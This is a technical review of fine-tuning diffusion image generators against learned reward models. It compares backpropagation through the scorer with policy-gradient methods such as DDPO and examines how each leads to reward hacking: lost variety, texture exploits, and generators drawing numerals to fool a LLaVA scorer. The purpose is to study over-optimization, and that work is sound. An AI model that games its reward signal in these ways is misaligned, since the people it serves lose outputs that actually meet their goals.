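# Gradient access to learned scorers and the exploitation of their errors

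## What gradient access to a scorer means

Developers of image generators and chatbots often train them with a scorer, a learned model that takes an output and returns a number for how good it is. The number stands in for human judgement, which is slow and expensive to collect for every output. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) give a small example in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4, which makes pictures from text prompts, using the names of 45 common animals as prompts. Their scorer was the LAION aesthetic predictor, which rates pictures from 1 to 10. They adjusted the generator's weights (the numbers inside the network that training changes) to raise the rating. The pictures improved at first, but eventually the generator produced very similar pictures, all with high ratings.

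The predictor rates one picture at a time, so the loss of variety did not lower the score. It has other limitations. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a linear model on top of CLIP, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers summarizing its content. Its training data were 176,000 human ratings, and the highest-rated images were mostly artwork. When Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion on the predictor's ratings, the model stopped making naturalistic animals and started making artistic drawings, which may or may not be what a user wants.

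### What a scorer gets wrong

The true objective is the quality that a scorer's makers want it to measure, and only human judgement or an independent test can establish it. A reward model is a scorer built from human preferences or labels. Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, describe the usual method, in which people pick the better of two images for the same prompt and developers fit a network that scores the picked image higher. The result is an imperfect proxy for human satisfaction.

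Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A learned scorer is trained on ratings that cover a small part of the space of possible images, and inside that part the score mostly matches quality. Outside it, nothing in training tied the score to quality, so some images will score high regardless of how good they are, and a generator trained for high scores tends to drift towards them. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) locates the problem in this region outside the data. The region can be very large when the ratings come from a fixed dataset.

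Over-optimization is the stage of training when the score keeps rising while the true objective stalls or falls. An exploit is an output, or a feature of outputs, that the scorer rates far above its true quality. With the near-identical animals, the exploit is a feature of the whole set, since each animal might be pleasant enough on its own. Much of the literature uses "reward hacking" for both over-optimization and exploits. Newer methods still have the problem. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) shows it on another simple set of animal prompts, and lists collapsed variety, repetitive structures and over-amplified local patterns as its usual signs.

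### One training step, two kinds of access

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, a type of model originally trained to predict the random noise mixed into real images. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, with the text prompt as a further input every time; Clark and colleagues used 50 steps. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, and a decoder expands the final result into pixels. Every stage is arithmetic on continuous numbers, so a small change to one weight slightly changes the finished picture and its score. Calculus can therefore be used to compute the effect of any weight on the score, provided the scorer is also differentiable, as neural networks generally are.

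With score-only access, the optimizer receives only the number that the scorer assigns to each sampled picture. Black and colleagues call their method for this setting denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). The current generator makes a batch of pictures, adding fresh random noise at every step, so each step is a random choice with a computable probability. The scorer then rates the finished pictures. Suppose four pictures for the same prompt get 5.1, 5.4, 5.5 and 6.0, for an average of 5.5. The update makes the denoising steps behind the 6.0 picture more probable and those behind the 5.1 and 5.4 pictures less probable, in proportion to each score's distance from the average. The calculation doesn't show which part of the best picture raised its score by the extra half point. The cause could be the light or a blur in one corner, and it would take many more samples to tell which.

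With gradient access, the optimizer can compute how the score changes with each component of the output. After the generator makes a picture and the scorer rates it, a backward pass through the scorer gives a derivative for every colour value of every pixel, measuring how much the score would change if that value increased slightly. For a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels this comes to 786,432 derivatives, where score-only access yields one number. Direct backpropagation continues the backward pass through the decoder and the denoising steps to compute a derivative for each of the generator's weights, then adjusts all the weights slightly to raise the score. Clark and colleagues could run the backward pass through all 50 steps, but they got better results when they limited it to the last step or the last few, probably because derivatives tend to explode over long chains of steps. They argue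 that reinforcement learning discards useful information when the scorer is differentiable. But reinforcement learning needs less memory, as Uehara and colleagues note, and it works with rewards that have no derivatives, such as the output of a physical simulation.

In policy-gradient methods such as DDPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common choice for training language models on human preferences, "gradient" refers to the gradient of the generator's own log-probabilities. It describes how the weights would have to change to make a given sample more likely, and the score only multiplies it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns readers on this point and adds that it is why such methods work where the reward process is not differentiable. Even when the scorer is a neural network with usable derivatives, policy optimization never evaluates them, as *ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid,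 Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025) points out in contrasting it with methods that do. *ReDiF* also notes that, over the same random sampling process, both approaches estimate the same gradient on average, which makes it harder to give a simple explanation of why their exploits should differ.

The terms used in the literature don't reliably show which kind of access an experiment involved, so one has to check what the training code differentiates. Uehara and colleagues classify direct backpropagation as reinforcement learning, alongside PPO, and *RRPO* (2025), a paper on emotional speech synthesis, uses "policy gradient" for a gradient that runs through the reward model. In an intermediate case, someone with score-only access collects scored samples, fits a differentiable imitation of the scorer and backpropagates through the imitation. Uehara and colleagues describe this method for rewards without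 derivatives. The resulting gradients are those of the imitation, which has its own errors.

### Why text interrupts the path

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. It computes a probability for every token on the list given the text so far, draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. The probabilities vary smoothly with the weights, but the drawn token either stays the same or changes abruptly. If a small change in the weights raises the probability of "good" from 0.30 to 0.31, the model will usually emit the same token given the same random numbers, and the score will not change. Occasionally it will emit a different token, and the score will jump. The derivative of the score through the emitted text is therefore zero almost everywhere and does not exist at the jumps. Lamba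 and colleagues contrast tokens, which are categories, with pixels, which have continuous values.

A developer with full access to a reward model still has no direct way to pass its gradient through generated text into a language model's weights. Policy-gradient training avoids this problem because it differentiates the probabilities the language model assigns to the text, rather than the text itself. Backpropagation needs a workaround, such as soft tokens, which are weighted mixtures of token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a network). *RRPO* uses a technique of this kind for speech tokens.

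Image generators can face a similar obstacle in the scorer. Common JPEG compression software supplies no derivatives, so Clark and colleagues had to write a differentiable version to train for compressibility. Tighkhorshid and colleagues chose two rewards, file size and a sharpness count, that change only in jumps, so backpropagation returns a gradient of zero. Full gradient access therefore needs both a differentiable scorer and an unbroken path from the output back to the generator's weights.

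### Speed, severity and type

Several papers assert that gradient access makes exploitation worse. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) describes first-order (derivative-based) optimization as generally more efficient but at higher risk of reward hacking. *RRPO* argues that the analytical gradient amplifies any flaw in the reward model and can quickly drive training to a degenerate solution. The first claim appears in a discussion of related work and the second is used to motivate a more robust reward model, so neither is a controlled comparison. "Worse" could also refer to the speed of exploitation, its severity or the type of exploit, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

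The speed claim is that gradients reach a given high score in fewer queries, meaning fewer outputs submitted to the scorer. With the same starting weights and the same scorer, the claim gains support if backpropagation reaches a set score in fewer queries than a well-tuned policy gradient. It loses support if both need about the same number, or if backpropagation needs fewer only when the policy gradient is badly tuned. Black and colleagues plot score against queries because they say scoring is the bottleneck in many applications, but a query count leaves out the memory and computation that a backward pass takes. Speed alone would be a fairly mild problem, because if both methods produce the same progression from good pictures to bad ones, the developer can stop the faster one earlier.

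The severity claim is that backpropagating through the scorer produces worse outputs than policy-gradient training at the same score, or at the same distance from the original model. Distance is usually measured by KL divergence, which is zero when the trained generator's outputs have the same distribution as the original's and grows as the two distributions differ more. A direct test would train one generator with each method, choose checkpoints with equal scores, and ask people to compare the pictures. If people consistently prefer the policy-gradient pictures, that supports the claim. If quality falls in the same way for both as the score rises, the claim fails, even if backpropagation reaches those scores much sooner. Results at equal score and at equal distance may differ, because one method may gain more score than the other for the same shift in distribution.

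*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) shows, on a related question, why methods should be compared at equal scores. A penalty on KL divergence slowed the rise of the score, but runs with and without it showed qualitatively similar hacking once they reached comparable scores. Comparing them after equal training time could have made the penalty appear to prevent hacking that it only delayed. Tighkhorshid and colleagues trained fast image generators to imitate slow ones, using either policy optimization or backpropagation with the same scorer, starting weights and budget. Policy optimization did better on FID, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones (18.84 against 21.72 in one setting, where lower is better), but here too, equal budgets don't guarantee equal scores. The backpropagation runs also used a noise-free sampling chain and a truncated backward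 pass, and the researchers say their comparison measures these differences together.

One claim is that gradient access leads to different types of exploits, which sampling would almost never find. Fine texture is the standard candidate. Thousands of tiny pixel changes, each in the direction that raises the score, can add up to a large gain. A generator that samples at random would almost never produce that exact pattern, so a policy gradient would have nothing to reinforce, whereas a backward pass computes the pattern directly. Clark and colleagues report a suggestive case in which they trained the generator so that an image classifier, ResNet-50, would label its pictures of other animals, such as mice, as cats. The animals mostly kept their shapes and took on cat-like textures. However, they report no policy-gradient run against the same classifier, so that method might have produced the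 textures too.

An exploit that recurs under backpropagation but is absent from policy-gradient runs that reach the same score would support the type claim. Finding the same exploit under both methods would count against it, and there is already a little evidence of this. When Black and colleagues rewarded large JPEG files, their policy gradient produced high-frequency noise and sharp edges. When Clark and colleagues backpropagated through a related reward, they also got strong high-frequency texture. Sampling can evidently find high-frequency noise, at least when almost any noise will do. But this is a weak test, because JPEG compression is not a learned scorer and adding noise is a straightforward way to make the files larger. It leaves open whether sampling could find the precise textures that a neural network happens to overrate.

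Over-optimization does not require gradient access. On their project's website, Black and colleagues report that optimizing any of their objectives with DDPO eventually destroyed all meaningful image content. When they used LLaVA, a model that describes images in words, to score how well pictures matched prompts for a given number of animals, the generator learned to draw text loosely resembling the number instead. A test of the type claim should also look for exploits like this one, because written text is a large, coherent change to a picture, and small pixel changes that each raise the score may not lead to it.

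## What theory says a gradient adds to a score

Direct backpropagation and policy-gradient training usually maximize the same quantity, the average score of the generator's outputs, but they estimate its gradient differently. In theory, this greatly affects how fast training proceeds but not where it would end if it ran to completion. It is harder to say whether the two methods should lead to different types of exploit, because that depends on the shape of the scorer and on how much random noise the sampler adds.

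### Two estimates of one slope

Let θ stand for the generator's weights, x for an output, r(x) for its score, and p(x; θ) for the probability that the generator produces x. Training adjusts θ to raise E[r(x)], the average score over the generator's outputs, which requires the gradient of that average with respect to θ. The survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) derives the two usual ways of getting this gradient.

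The score-function estimator differentiates the probabilities. The average score is a sum over all possible outputs of p(x; θ) times r(x), and only p depends on the weights. Since the derivative of p equals p times the derivative of log p, the sum turns back into an average over outputs:

∇E[r(x)] = E[r(x) · ∇ log p(x; θ)]

A program can estimate the right-hand side without differentiating r, by drawing outputs, scoring them and averaging. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, does this, and DDPO and PPO build on it. (Statisticians call ∇ log p the score function, which is unrelated to the learned scorer.) The average of ∇ log p is zero because probabilities add up to one, so a developer can subtract a constant, called the baseline, from every score without changing the mean of the estimate. In the earlier example of four pictures, the baseline was the average score of 5.5.

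The pathwise estimator differentiates the scorer. A sampler starts from random numbers ε, whose distribution doesn't depend on the weights, and turns them into an output x = f(ε, θ). With ε held fixed, the score is an ordinary function of the weights, and the chain rule gives its derivative:

∇E[r(x)] = E[∇ r(f(ε, θ))]

Direct backpropagation computes the expression inside the brackets for each sample.

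Both formulas have the same left-hand side, so with the same random sampling both estimates have the same mean. For example, let x = μ + ε, where ε is a standard Gaussian, and let the score be x². The average score is μ² + 1, and its slope is 2μ. A single pathwise estimate is 2(μ + ε), and a single score-function estimate is (μ + ε)²ε. Both average to 2μ, but at μ = 1 the variance is 4 for the pathwise estimate and 30 for the score-function estimate.

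Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) prove in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* that the score-function estimate is correct on average even when the objective has jumps, but their proof for the pathwise estimate requires the objective to be continuous. Neural scorers are generally continuous, so most of them meet this condition for the equality, though some only narrowly.

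### The price of dimension

A linear scorer has the form r(x) = g·x, where g is a fixed unit vector. Suppose the output x has d components and follows a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance 1 in every direction, and the optimizer can change only μ. The average score is g·μ, so its gradient with respect to μ is g. The scorer's derivative, which backpropagation computes, is also g at every x, so a single sample gives the exact gradient.

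For the score-function estimator, with the average score as baseline, one sample gives the vector (g·ε)ε, where ε = x − μ. This is the sample's random displacement multiplied by how much that displacement changed the score. Along g, the vector has mean 1 and variance 2. Along each of the other d − 1 directions, it has mean 0 and variance 1, which is pure noise. The total variance is therefore d + 1. Averaging N samples divides the variance by N, and the true gradient has a squared length of 1, so the noise matches the signal when N = d + 1. Stable Diffusion compresses a 512 by 512 picture to 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 components, so one rough estimate of the gradient takes 16,385 scored samples, while backpropagation needs one backward pass.

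If the average score is 5.5 and the developer leaves out the baseline, the count rises to about 512,000, because every sample then pushes μ along its own displacement whether it scored well or badly.

An optimizer can take a tiny step after each sample, without waiting for a good estimate, and let the errors cancel over time. Policy-gradient training does something close to this. But progress per sample is still smaller by about a factor of d. On a curved objective, with a true gradient of length 1, the best expected gain from a single step is inversely proportional to the average squared length of the estimate. That average is 1 for backpropagation and d + 2 for the score-function estimator, so the score-function estimator makes about 16,000 times less progress per sample.

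General results in optimization theory give the same factor. In *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions* (2017), Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny proved that methods using only function values need at most about d times as many iterations as gradient methods. In *Optimal Rates for Zero-Order Convex Optimization* (2015), John Duchi and colleagues studied noisy functions that can be queried at two points at a time. They found that after a given number of queries, the error is at most about √d times that of a gradient method. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, matching the gradient method takes about d times as many. They also proved that no method restricted to function values can do much better in the worst case. These bounds hold for convex (roughly bowl-shaped) functions. Scorers and generators are not convex, so the bounds are only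 a guide for them.

*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* explains that the variance of the pathwise estimate can't exceed the square of the scorer's steepest slope, however many components the output has. The survey also tests the score-function estimator on a function that sums D components. The variance rises with the square of D, even though the derivative being estimated is zero and the estimator returns only noise.

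### What a pretrained generator changes

In the linear example, the optimizer can move every component of the output independently. This is harder with a trained generator, because small changes to its weights mostly alter whole features, such as colour, pose or style, and changing one shifts thousands of components together.

Suppose that changes in the weights can move the output along only m of the d directions, all equally easily, and that a fraction s of the scorer's squared slope lies along those m directions. Repeating the earlier calculation for the weights shows that noise equals signal at 1 + m/s samples. If m is 100 and the slope lies entirely along those directions, this happens at 101 samples instead of 16,385. Policy-gradient training of Stable Diffusion works in practice, which is consistent with an effective dimension well below the nominal one.

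If instead only 1% of the squared slope lies along the generator's easy directions, s is 0.01 and the formula gives a count of 10,001 again. One would expect this from a scorer that responds mostly to fine texture the generator doesn't readily produce. Backpropagation still needs only a single pass, but the gradient it returns is smaller, because the chain rule discards the 99% of the squared slope that lies in directions the weights can't move the output. So whichever method trains the generator, there is some protection against textures it doesn't readily produce. How much is unclear, since a network with hundreds of millions of weights can in principle move its outputs in many directions.

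Related evidence suggests that gradients have fewer effective dimensions than a network has parameters. In *How to Guess a Gradient*, Singhal, Cheung and colleagues (2023) show that neural network gradients lie in a predictable low-dimensional subspace, which depends on the architecture and on the features coming into each layer. Using this structure considerably improved gradient-free training, but a large gap to exact gradients remained. Their work concerns network training in general rather than the fine-tuning of pretrained generators.

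### Where both methods end

In theory, training ends in the same place with or without the gradient, which makes the gradient's greater speed matter less. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that maximizing the average score, with no other constraint, concentrates all probability on the output that scores highest for the prompt. If a generator gives some probability to an output that scores 6 while another output scores 7, moving that probability to the better one raises the average. The average can keep rising this way until no output that scores below the maximum has any probability left.

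The formal proof uses a Lagrange multiplier λ to enforce the rule that probabilities add up to one. The generator then maximizes the sum of p(x)·(r(x) − λ), where p(x) is the probability of output x and r(x) is its score. If λ were below the highest score, the generator could increase this sum without limit by giving the top-scoring outputs more probability. If λ were above the highest score, the generator would give every output zero probability. Both cases break the rule, so λ must equal the highest score, and every output with a lower score gets zero probability. When several outputs tie for the highest score, any mixture of them is optimal. The result holds for any training algorithm and any kind of scorer.

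Jena and colleagues conclude that reward hacking comes from the objective itself and not from deficient scorers. They contrast this with Clark and colleagues, who took hacking as a sign of deficiencies in the reward and saw finding them efficiently as a crucial step towards fixing them. The disagreement is partly about what "reward hacking" means. Jena and colleagues mean mainly the collapse of variety, which would happen even with a perfect scorer, because the generator would produce the same excellent picture every time. Whether that one picture is excellent or terrible depends on the scorer's errors, which the proof doesn't cover. Clark and colleagues' point still holds for exploits of those errors, and it gives a reason to want gradient access during testing. A developer who finds a scorer's errors quickly can repair them before a slower optimizer reaches them in deployment.

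The proof does explain why one remedy failed. Clark and colleagues had tried dropout, which disables a random part of the scorer at each evaluation, but the generator still collapsed at dropout rates above 95%. Jena and colleagues point out that averaging over all the random choices gives another fixed scorer, with its own highest-scoring output. They concede that a real generator may be unable to represent the single-output optimum. However, they still saw a severe loss of variety with LoRA, which restricts what the generator can become by training only a small set of added weights.

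Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. If p₀ is the original distribution of outputs and q the new one, the objective becomes E[r(x)] − β·KL(q‖p₀), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Define a third distribution, p*(x) = p₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β)/Z, with Z the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. A line of algebra turns the objective into

β log Z − β·KL(q‖p*)

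The first term doesn't depend on q, and the KL divergence is smallest when q equals p*. So the best q is p*, the original distribution with each output reweighted by exp(r/β). Uehara and colleagues use this as the target for fine-tuning and show that a diffusion model reaches it if the penalty applies at every denoising step and training can also adjust the distribution of the starting noise. They present PPO and direct backpropagation as two algorithms for the same objective.

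Gradient access therefore doesn't make exploitation more severe at the optimum. Any difference in severity must come from unfinished training, separate local optima, or practical choices that make one method optimize a slightly different objective.

### The route to the optimum

Real training runs stop early, so the path they take matters more than where they would eventually end up. Because the two methods' gradient estimates have the same mean, they follow the same path if both sample in the same way and take plain gradient steps small enough for the noise to average out. They pass through the same generators in the same order and pick up the same exploits at the same scores, but the policy gradient needs many more samples to get there.

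With realistic step sizes, the policy gradient's noise doesn't average out completely, so which method looks more severe can depend on whether they are compared at equal score or at equal KL divergence. In the linear example, the KL divergence is half the squared distance that μ has moved. Backpropagation gains one point of score by moving μ one unit along g, at a KL divergence of 0.5. A policy gradient that takes 100 steps of size 0.01, with 256 samples per step, gains the same point on average, but μ also wanders in directions that don't affect the score, which raises the expected KL divergence to about 0.82. The policy gradient therefore moves the generator further from the original for the same score, while backpropagation reaches a higher score at the same KL divergence. If that score comes from an exploit, backpropagation has more of the exploit.

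The idea of a shared path is harder to defend when exploits are rare. An exploit might appear in one in a million of the original model's outputs and score 10 points above all the others, which score the same. At β = 1, the reweighting formula gives the exploit an optimal weight of 10⁻⁶ × exp(10), or about 0.022, relative to all other outputs combined, so it makes up about 2% of outputs. At β = 0.5 the weight is 10⁻⁶ × exp(20), or about 485, and the exploit makes up 99.8%. The share rises so sharply because moving all probability to the exploit adds ln(10⁶), or 13.8, units of KL divergence. The resulting penalty is 13.8 points at β = 1, which exceeds the 10-point gain, but only 6.9 points at β = 0.5.

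Yet 50,000 samples from the original model have only a 5% chance of containing the exploit, and a 50% chance takes about 693,000 samples. A developer could inspect tens of thousands of pictures, see nothing wrong, choose β = 0.5, and end up with an optimum that is almost entirely the exploit. Rejection sampling, which draws many outputs from the original model and keeps the best, has the same difficulty. Uehara and colleagues note that it works well only when the original model has a high probability of producing high-scoring samples.

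Whether training reaches the exploit depends on how the scorer rates the outputs between it and ordinary ones. Suppose the exploit consists of three features, each present in one picture in a hundred, independently of the others. If each feature adds a third of the 10 points, a batch of 256 pictures contains two or three examples of each on average. A policy gradient reinforces the features separately, so they soon appear together, and the full combination doesn't have to be drawn by luck first. If the 10 points arrive only when all three features are present, a policy gradient has nothing to reinforce until the one-in-a-million picture appears. A backward pass through an ordinary picture finds no slope either, so both methods can reach such an isolated spike in the score only by luck.

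Gradient access helps most when the slope is small and spread over many components. Suppose that, in the 16,384-dimensional space of the linear example, the score rises by only 0.01 points per unit of movement towards a particular texture. Random displacements in that space have a typical length of √16,384, or 128. Moving that far directly towards the texture would add 1.28 points, with a change no larger than the sampler's ordinary noise. The chance that a single random displacement falls within 60 degrees of this direction is below one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, but following the gradient can move towards the texture even though no sample has ever shown it.

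This is weaker evidence than it seems for the claim that sampling would almost never find such textures, because a policy gradient doesn't have to draw the finished texture, just as it didn't have to draw all three features at once. Samples that lean slightly towards the texture score slightly higher on average, and for steps of the same size the expected movement along it is identical under both methods. But the policy gradient has to take smaller steps. In this simple model, the apparent difference in type is therefore a difference in speed, large enough that a policy-gradient run with an ordinary budget might stop before the texture appears.

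Adam, the optimizer used in much neural-network training, could lead backpropagation and a policy gradient to collect different exploits on the way to the same score. It divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. Under backpropagation, a weight with a small but steady gradient therefore moves about as fast as a weight with a large one. Adam doesn't amplify small gradients this way under a policy gradient, because noise makes up most of the recent size for nearly every weight. This is an inference from Adam's update rule, not a measured effect.

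### Sampling noise as a filter

The shared path also requires both methods to use the same sampling noise, and in practice they often don't. Let the score contain a ripple, A·cos(kx), where a larger k means finer waves. If the sampler adds Gaussian noise of size σ around a mean μ, the average of the ripple is

A·cos(kμ)·exp(−k²σ²/2)

At kσ = 1, about 61% of the ripple's height survives. At kσ = 3 only 1.1% does, and at kσ = 5 almost none. The average score therefore loses the scorer's fine, steep features but keeps its broad ones. Since both estimators target this average, noise protects both against exploits that depend on an exact pattern.

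Suh and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated ball that strikes a pivoting bar. The optimizer adjusts the shot to transfer as much angular momentum as possible. Following the exact gradient moves the shot further towards the end of the bar until the ball misses. With noise added, some samples miss before the average shot does, so the optimizer settles at a safer point. An image exploit that requires thousands of pixels to take precise values is like a shot at the end of the bar, because small changes can make either fail.

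A policy gradient must add noise at every sampling step to have probabilities to differentiate, but a developer can backpropagate through a chain with no noise. If the developer compares these two methods, only the policy-gradient run has the noise's filtering effect, and its pictures might show fewer fine-textured exploits for that reason alone. The comparison by Tighkhorshid and colleagues had this difference. Backpropagating through the same noisy chain would be a cleaner experiment. The filter also depends on when the noise enters, because later denoising steps can turn early noise into a coherent change of pose or colour, which does little to blur the scorer's response to individual pixels.

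### Steep scorers and long chains

Averaging over noise smooths out a ripple, but individual pathwise estimates still contain it. Each backward pass returns the slope at one point, which on a steep ripple is large and equally likely to be positive or negative. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) plots this effect for a shallow bowl with a sine wave on top, under Gaussian noise of size 0.3. At low wave frequencies, the pathwise estimate has lower variance than the estimate from function values. Its variance grows with frequency while the other's stays constant, so past some frequency the function values give the better estimate of the same gradient. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* reports a similar reversal for cos(kx).

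These examples are one-dimensional, and higher dimension favors the pathwise estimate. For a fast ripple of height A along one direction, the variance of the pathwise estimate is about A²k²/2 and that of the score-function estimate is about dA²/(2σ²), so the pathwise estimate is noisier only when kσ exceeds √d. With 16,384 dimensions, kσ has to exceed 128, which requires an extremely steep ripple. With an effective dimension of 100, it has to exceed 10, which a rough scorer might plausibly do.

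Backpropagation fails differently when the score jumps. Suppose the score is 0 below some threshold and 1 above it, and x is Gaussian with its mean two standard deviations below the threshold. About 2.3% of samples score 1, so a policy gradient can estimate which way to move the mean. The derivative is zero on both sides of the threshold, however, so every backward pass returns zero. Replacing the jump with a continuous ramp 0.0001 wide makes the backpropagated gradient correct on average but doesn't help much. The slope on the ramp is 10,000, but only about five samples in a million land on it, so a batch of 1,000 will almost certainly return only zeros. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias. The variance measured in such a batch is also zero, so it doesn't reveal the error.

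They found that this not only slowed progress but, in their examples, led the two estimators to different local minima, as if they were operating on different landscapes. This is the clearest theoretical reason that the two could lead to different types of exploit. Unexpectedly, it implies that a policy gradient could find a high-scoring region behind a sharp threshold that backpropagation never detects. The written numbers that DDPO found in Black and colleagues' experiment might be an example, if a half-formed numeral does not raise the score, though nobody has shown that the LLaVA score has such a threshold.

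Researchers disagree about how often empirical bias matters in practice. In *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) found that controlling the variance at each time step was enough for strong performance on standard robot-control tasks, without any check for jumps, and that empirical bias appeared to play a minimal role. Collisions and friction in robot simulators produce sharper thresholds than most neural scorers are likely to have, so the bias is probably no worse in scorers, though this is a guess based on evidence from simulators.

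Their method also shows why these weaknesses limit backpropagation more than gradient access. A developer who can differentiate the scorer can also read its scores, and can mix both estimates. If the score-function estimate has variance V₀ and the pathwise estimate V₁, and their errors are uncorrelated, the mixture with the lowest variance gives the pathwise estimate a weight of V₀/(V₀ + V₁). For example, with variances of 9 and 1, the pathwise estimate gets 90% of the weight and the mixture has a variance of 0.9, lower than either alone. Onoda and colleagues also test for signs of a jump and use only the scores when they find them. An optimizer built this way keeps the speed of gradients where the score changes smoothly and can still detect a reward that appears only past a threshold.

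The last difficulty comes from the generator, because backpropagation through many sampling steps multiplies together one matrix of derivatives per step. Over 50 steps, small differences grow about 9,100 times if each step multiplies them by 1.2, and shrink to about one seventy-thousandth if each step multiplies them by 0.8. Metz and colleagues trace exploding gradients in physics simulation, learned optimizers and molecular dynamics to this product. Suh and colleagues found that stiff or chaotic systems can make the pathwise estimate the noisier of the two, and *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) cites their two factors that decide which is noisier, the smoothness of the reward and the size of the derivatives at each step.

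Truncating the backward pass, as Clark and colleagues did, keeps the gradient from growing too large but leaves out part of it, so the estimate becomes biased. Metz and colleagues tried truncation on a simulated four-legged robot that had to learn to walk over 400 simulation steps. The full backward pass never produced a useful gait, despite an extensive search over settings. Very short passes taught the robot to lunge a short distance and stay on its feet, which works well over a few steps but poorly over 400. Only a narrow range of intermediate lengths produced walking, and PPO easily outperformed all of these runs.

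Image generators could show a similar bias. Jena and colleagues argue that early denoising steps determine the broad kind of picture, while late steps add fine detail. A backward pass limited to the last few steps therefore carries information mainly about how detail affects the score, so training might favour texture exploits over changes of subject or composition. The bias may be weaker than this suggests, because the generator uses the same weights at every step and training on late steps also changes the early ones. If generators trained by backpropagation do turn out to favour texture exploits, the truncated backward pass is a possible cause. A developer could test this by lengthening the backward pass while keeping the scorer and the noise the same.

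## How much faster gradients raise scores in image generators

Theory predicts that gradients raise scores faster, but not by how much, because nobody knows how many directions a pretrained generator can easily move in. Experiments on Stable Diffusion have found advantages from 25-fold to more than 200-fold. The experiments used different scorers and counted different things, and their gradient methods differ in how much of the denoising chain the gradient passes through.

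### From a score to a weight update

In DDPO, the network takes a noisy picture and predicts a mean μ for the next, slightly cleaner one. The sampler then adds Gaussian noise of known size σ to produce a picture x, whose log-probability is −(x − μ)²/2σ² apart from a constant. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) gives the full update, which sums the gradients of this log-probability over all denoising steps and multiplies the sum by the score of the finished output. A score above the baseline moves each predicted mean towards the random sample drawn at that step, and a score below it moves each mean away. Because all the steps share one score, the update does not distinguish helpful steps from harmful ones.

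Because sampling and scoring take a lot of computation, a common version of DDPO makes several updates from each batch of images. After the first update, the weights differ from those that generated the images, so the method multiplies each term by the ratio of the new probability to the old, and clips that ratio when it is too far from 1.

Reward feedback learning (ReFL), which Jiazheng Xu and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the scorer's gradient but avoids backpropagating through most of the sampling steps. The sampler runs without recording derivatives until a randomly chosen late step, which in Clark and colleagues' version is one of the last 20 out of 50. At that step, the network estimates the noise left in the picture, and ReFL subtracts all of it at once to predict the clean image. The scorer rates this prediction instead of a finished picture, and ReFL backpropagates through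 the single network call that produced the prediction. The prediction is blurrier when more noise remains.

Clark and colleagues' own method, Direct Reward Fine-Tuning (DRaFT), backpropagates from the finished picture through all 50 steps. The backward pass needs intermediate values from every network call, so doing this naively takes about a terabyte of memory for one picture, according to *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023). Training only LoRA weights brought that down to about 500 gigabytes. Gradient checkpointing, which stores a few intermediate values and recomputes the others during the backward pass, brought it down to 15 gigabytes.

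DRaFT-K passes the gradient back through only the last K steps. DRaFT-LV (for "low variance") sets K to 1 and computes extra gradients from each finished picture. It adds a little fresh noise to the picture, removes it with one network call, scores the result and adds that gradient to the total. Clark and colleagues did this twice per picture. Since generating the picture already took 50 network calls, the extra work added about 10% to the computation, and training went roughly twice as fast as with DRaFT-1.

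Prabhudesai and colleagues' method, AlignProp, draws K at random between 0 and 50 for each update, so the gradient sometimes includes the early steps. The last step still enters nearly every update and the first almost none. The formula doesn't weight the steps to compensate, so some of the bias towards late steps remains.

### Two speed-ups from 2023

The figure of more than 200 comes from Clark and colleagues' experiment with Stable Diffusion 1.4, the 45 animal prompts and the LAION aesthetic predictor. They claim that their methods maximize the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, which reached 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries. That DDPO result comes from a rerun by Kevin Black, the DDPO paper's first author, because the paper's original aesthetic results came from code with a bug. If "faster" refers to the number of queries needed to reach 7.4, DRaFT needed fewer than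 250 images, or about 62 updates at Clark and colleagues' batch size of four. Their small training runs lasted 2,000 updates and took about an hour and a half on four Google TPUv4 chips.

Prabhudesai and colleagues measured a 25-fold advantage for AlignProp, in both data and time. For the timing they used Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2), a reward model that other researchers built by fine-tuning CLIP on about 798,000 human rankings of images. On the same four A100 GPUs and with the same batch size, AlignProp reached a score of 2.8 in 48 minutes and DDPO took about 23 hours. (That is closer to 29-fold, though "about 23 hours" is a rounded figure.)

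The eightfold gap between two measurements of roughly the same thing has several ordinary explanations. One is the unit of measurement. DDPO needs a backward pass through the network at each denoising step it trains on, since each step has its own probability, whereas DRaFT-1 needs only one per picture. A ratio of queries could therefore understate DRaFT-1's advantage in computation. AlignProp's backward pass covers 25 steps on average, and Prabhudesai and colleagues say it doubles the processing needed for a training step.

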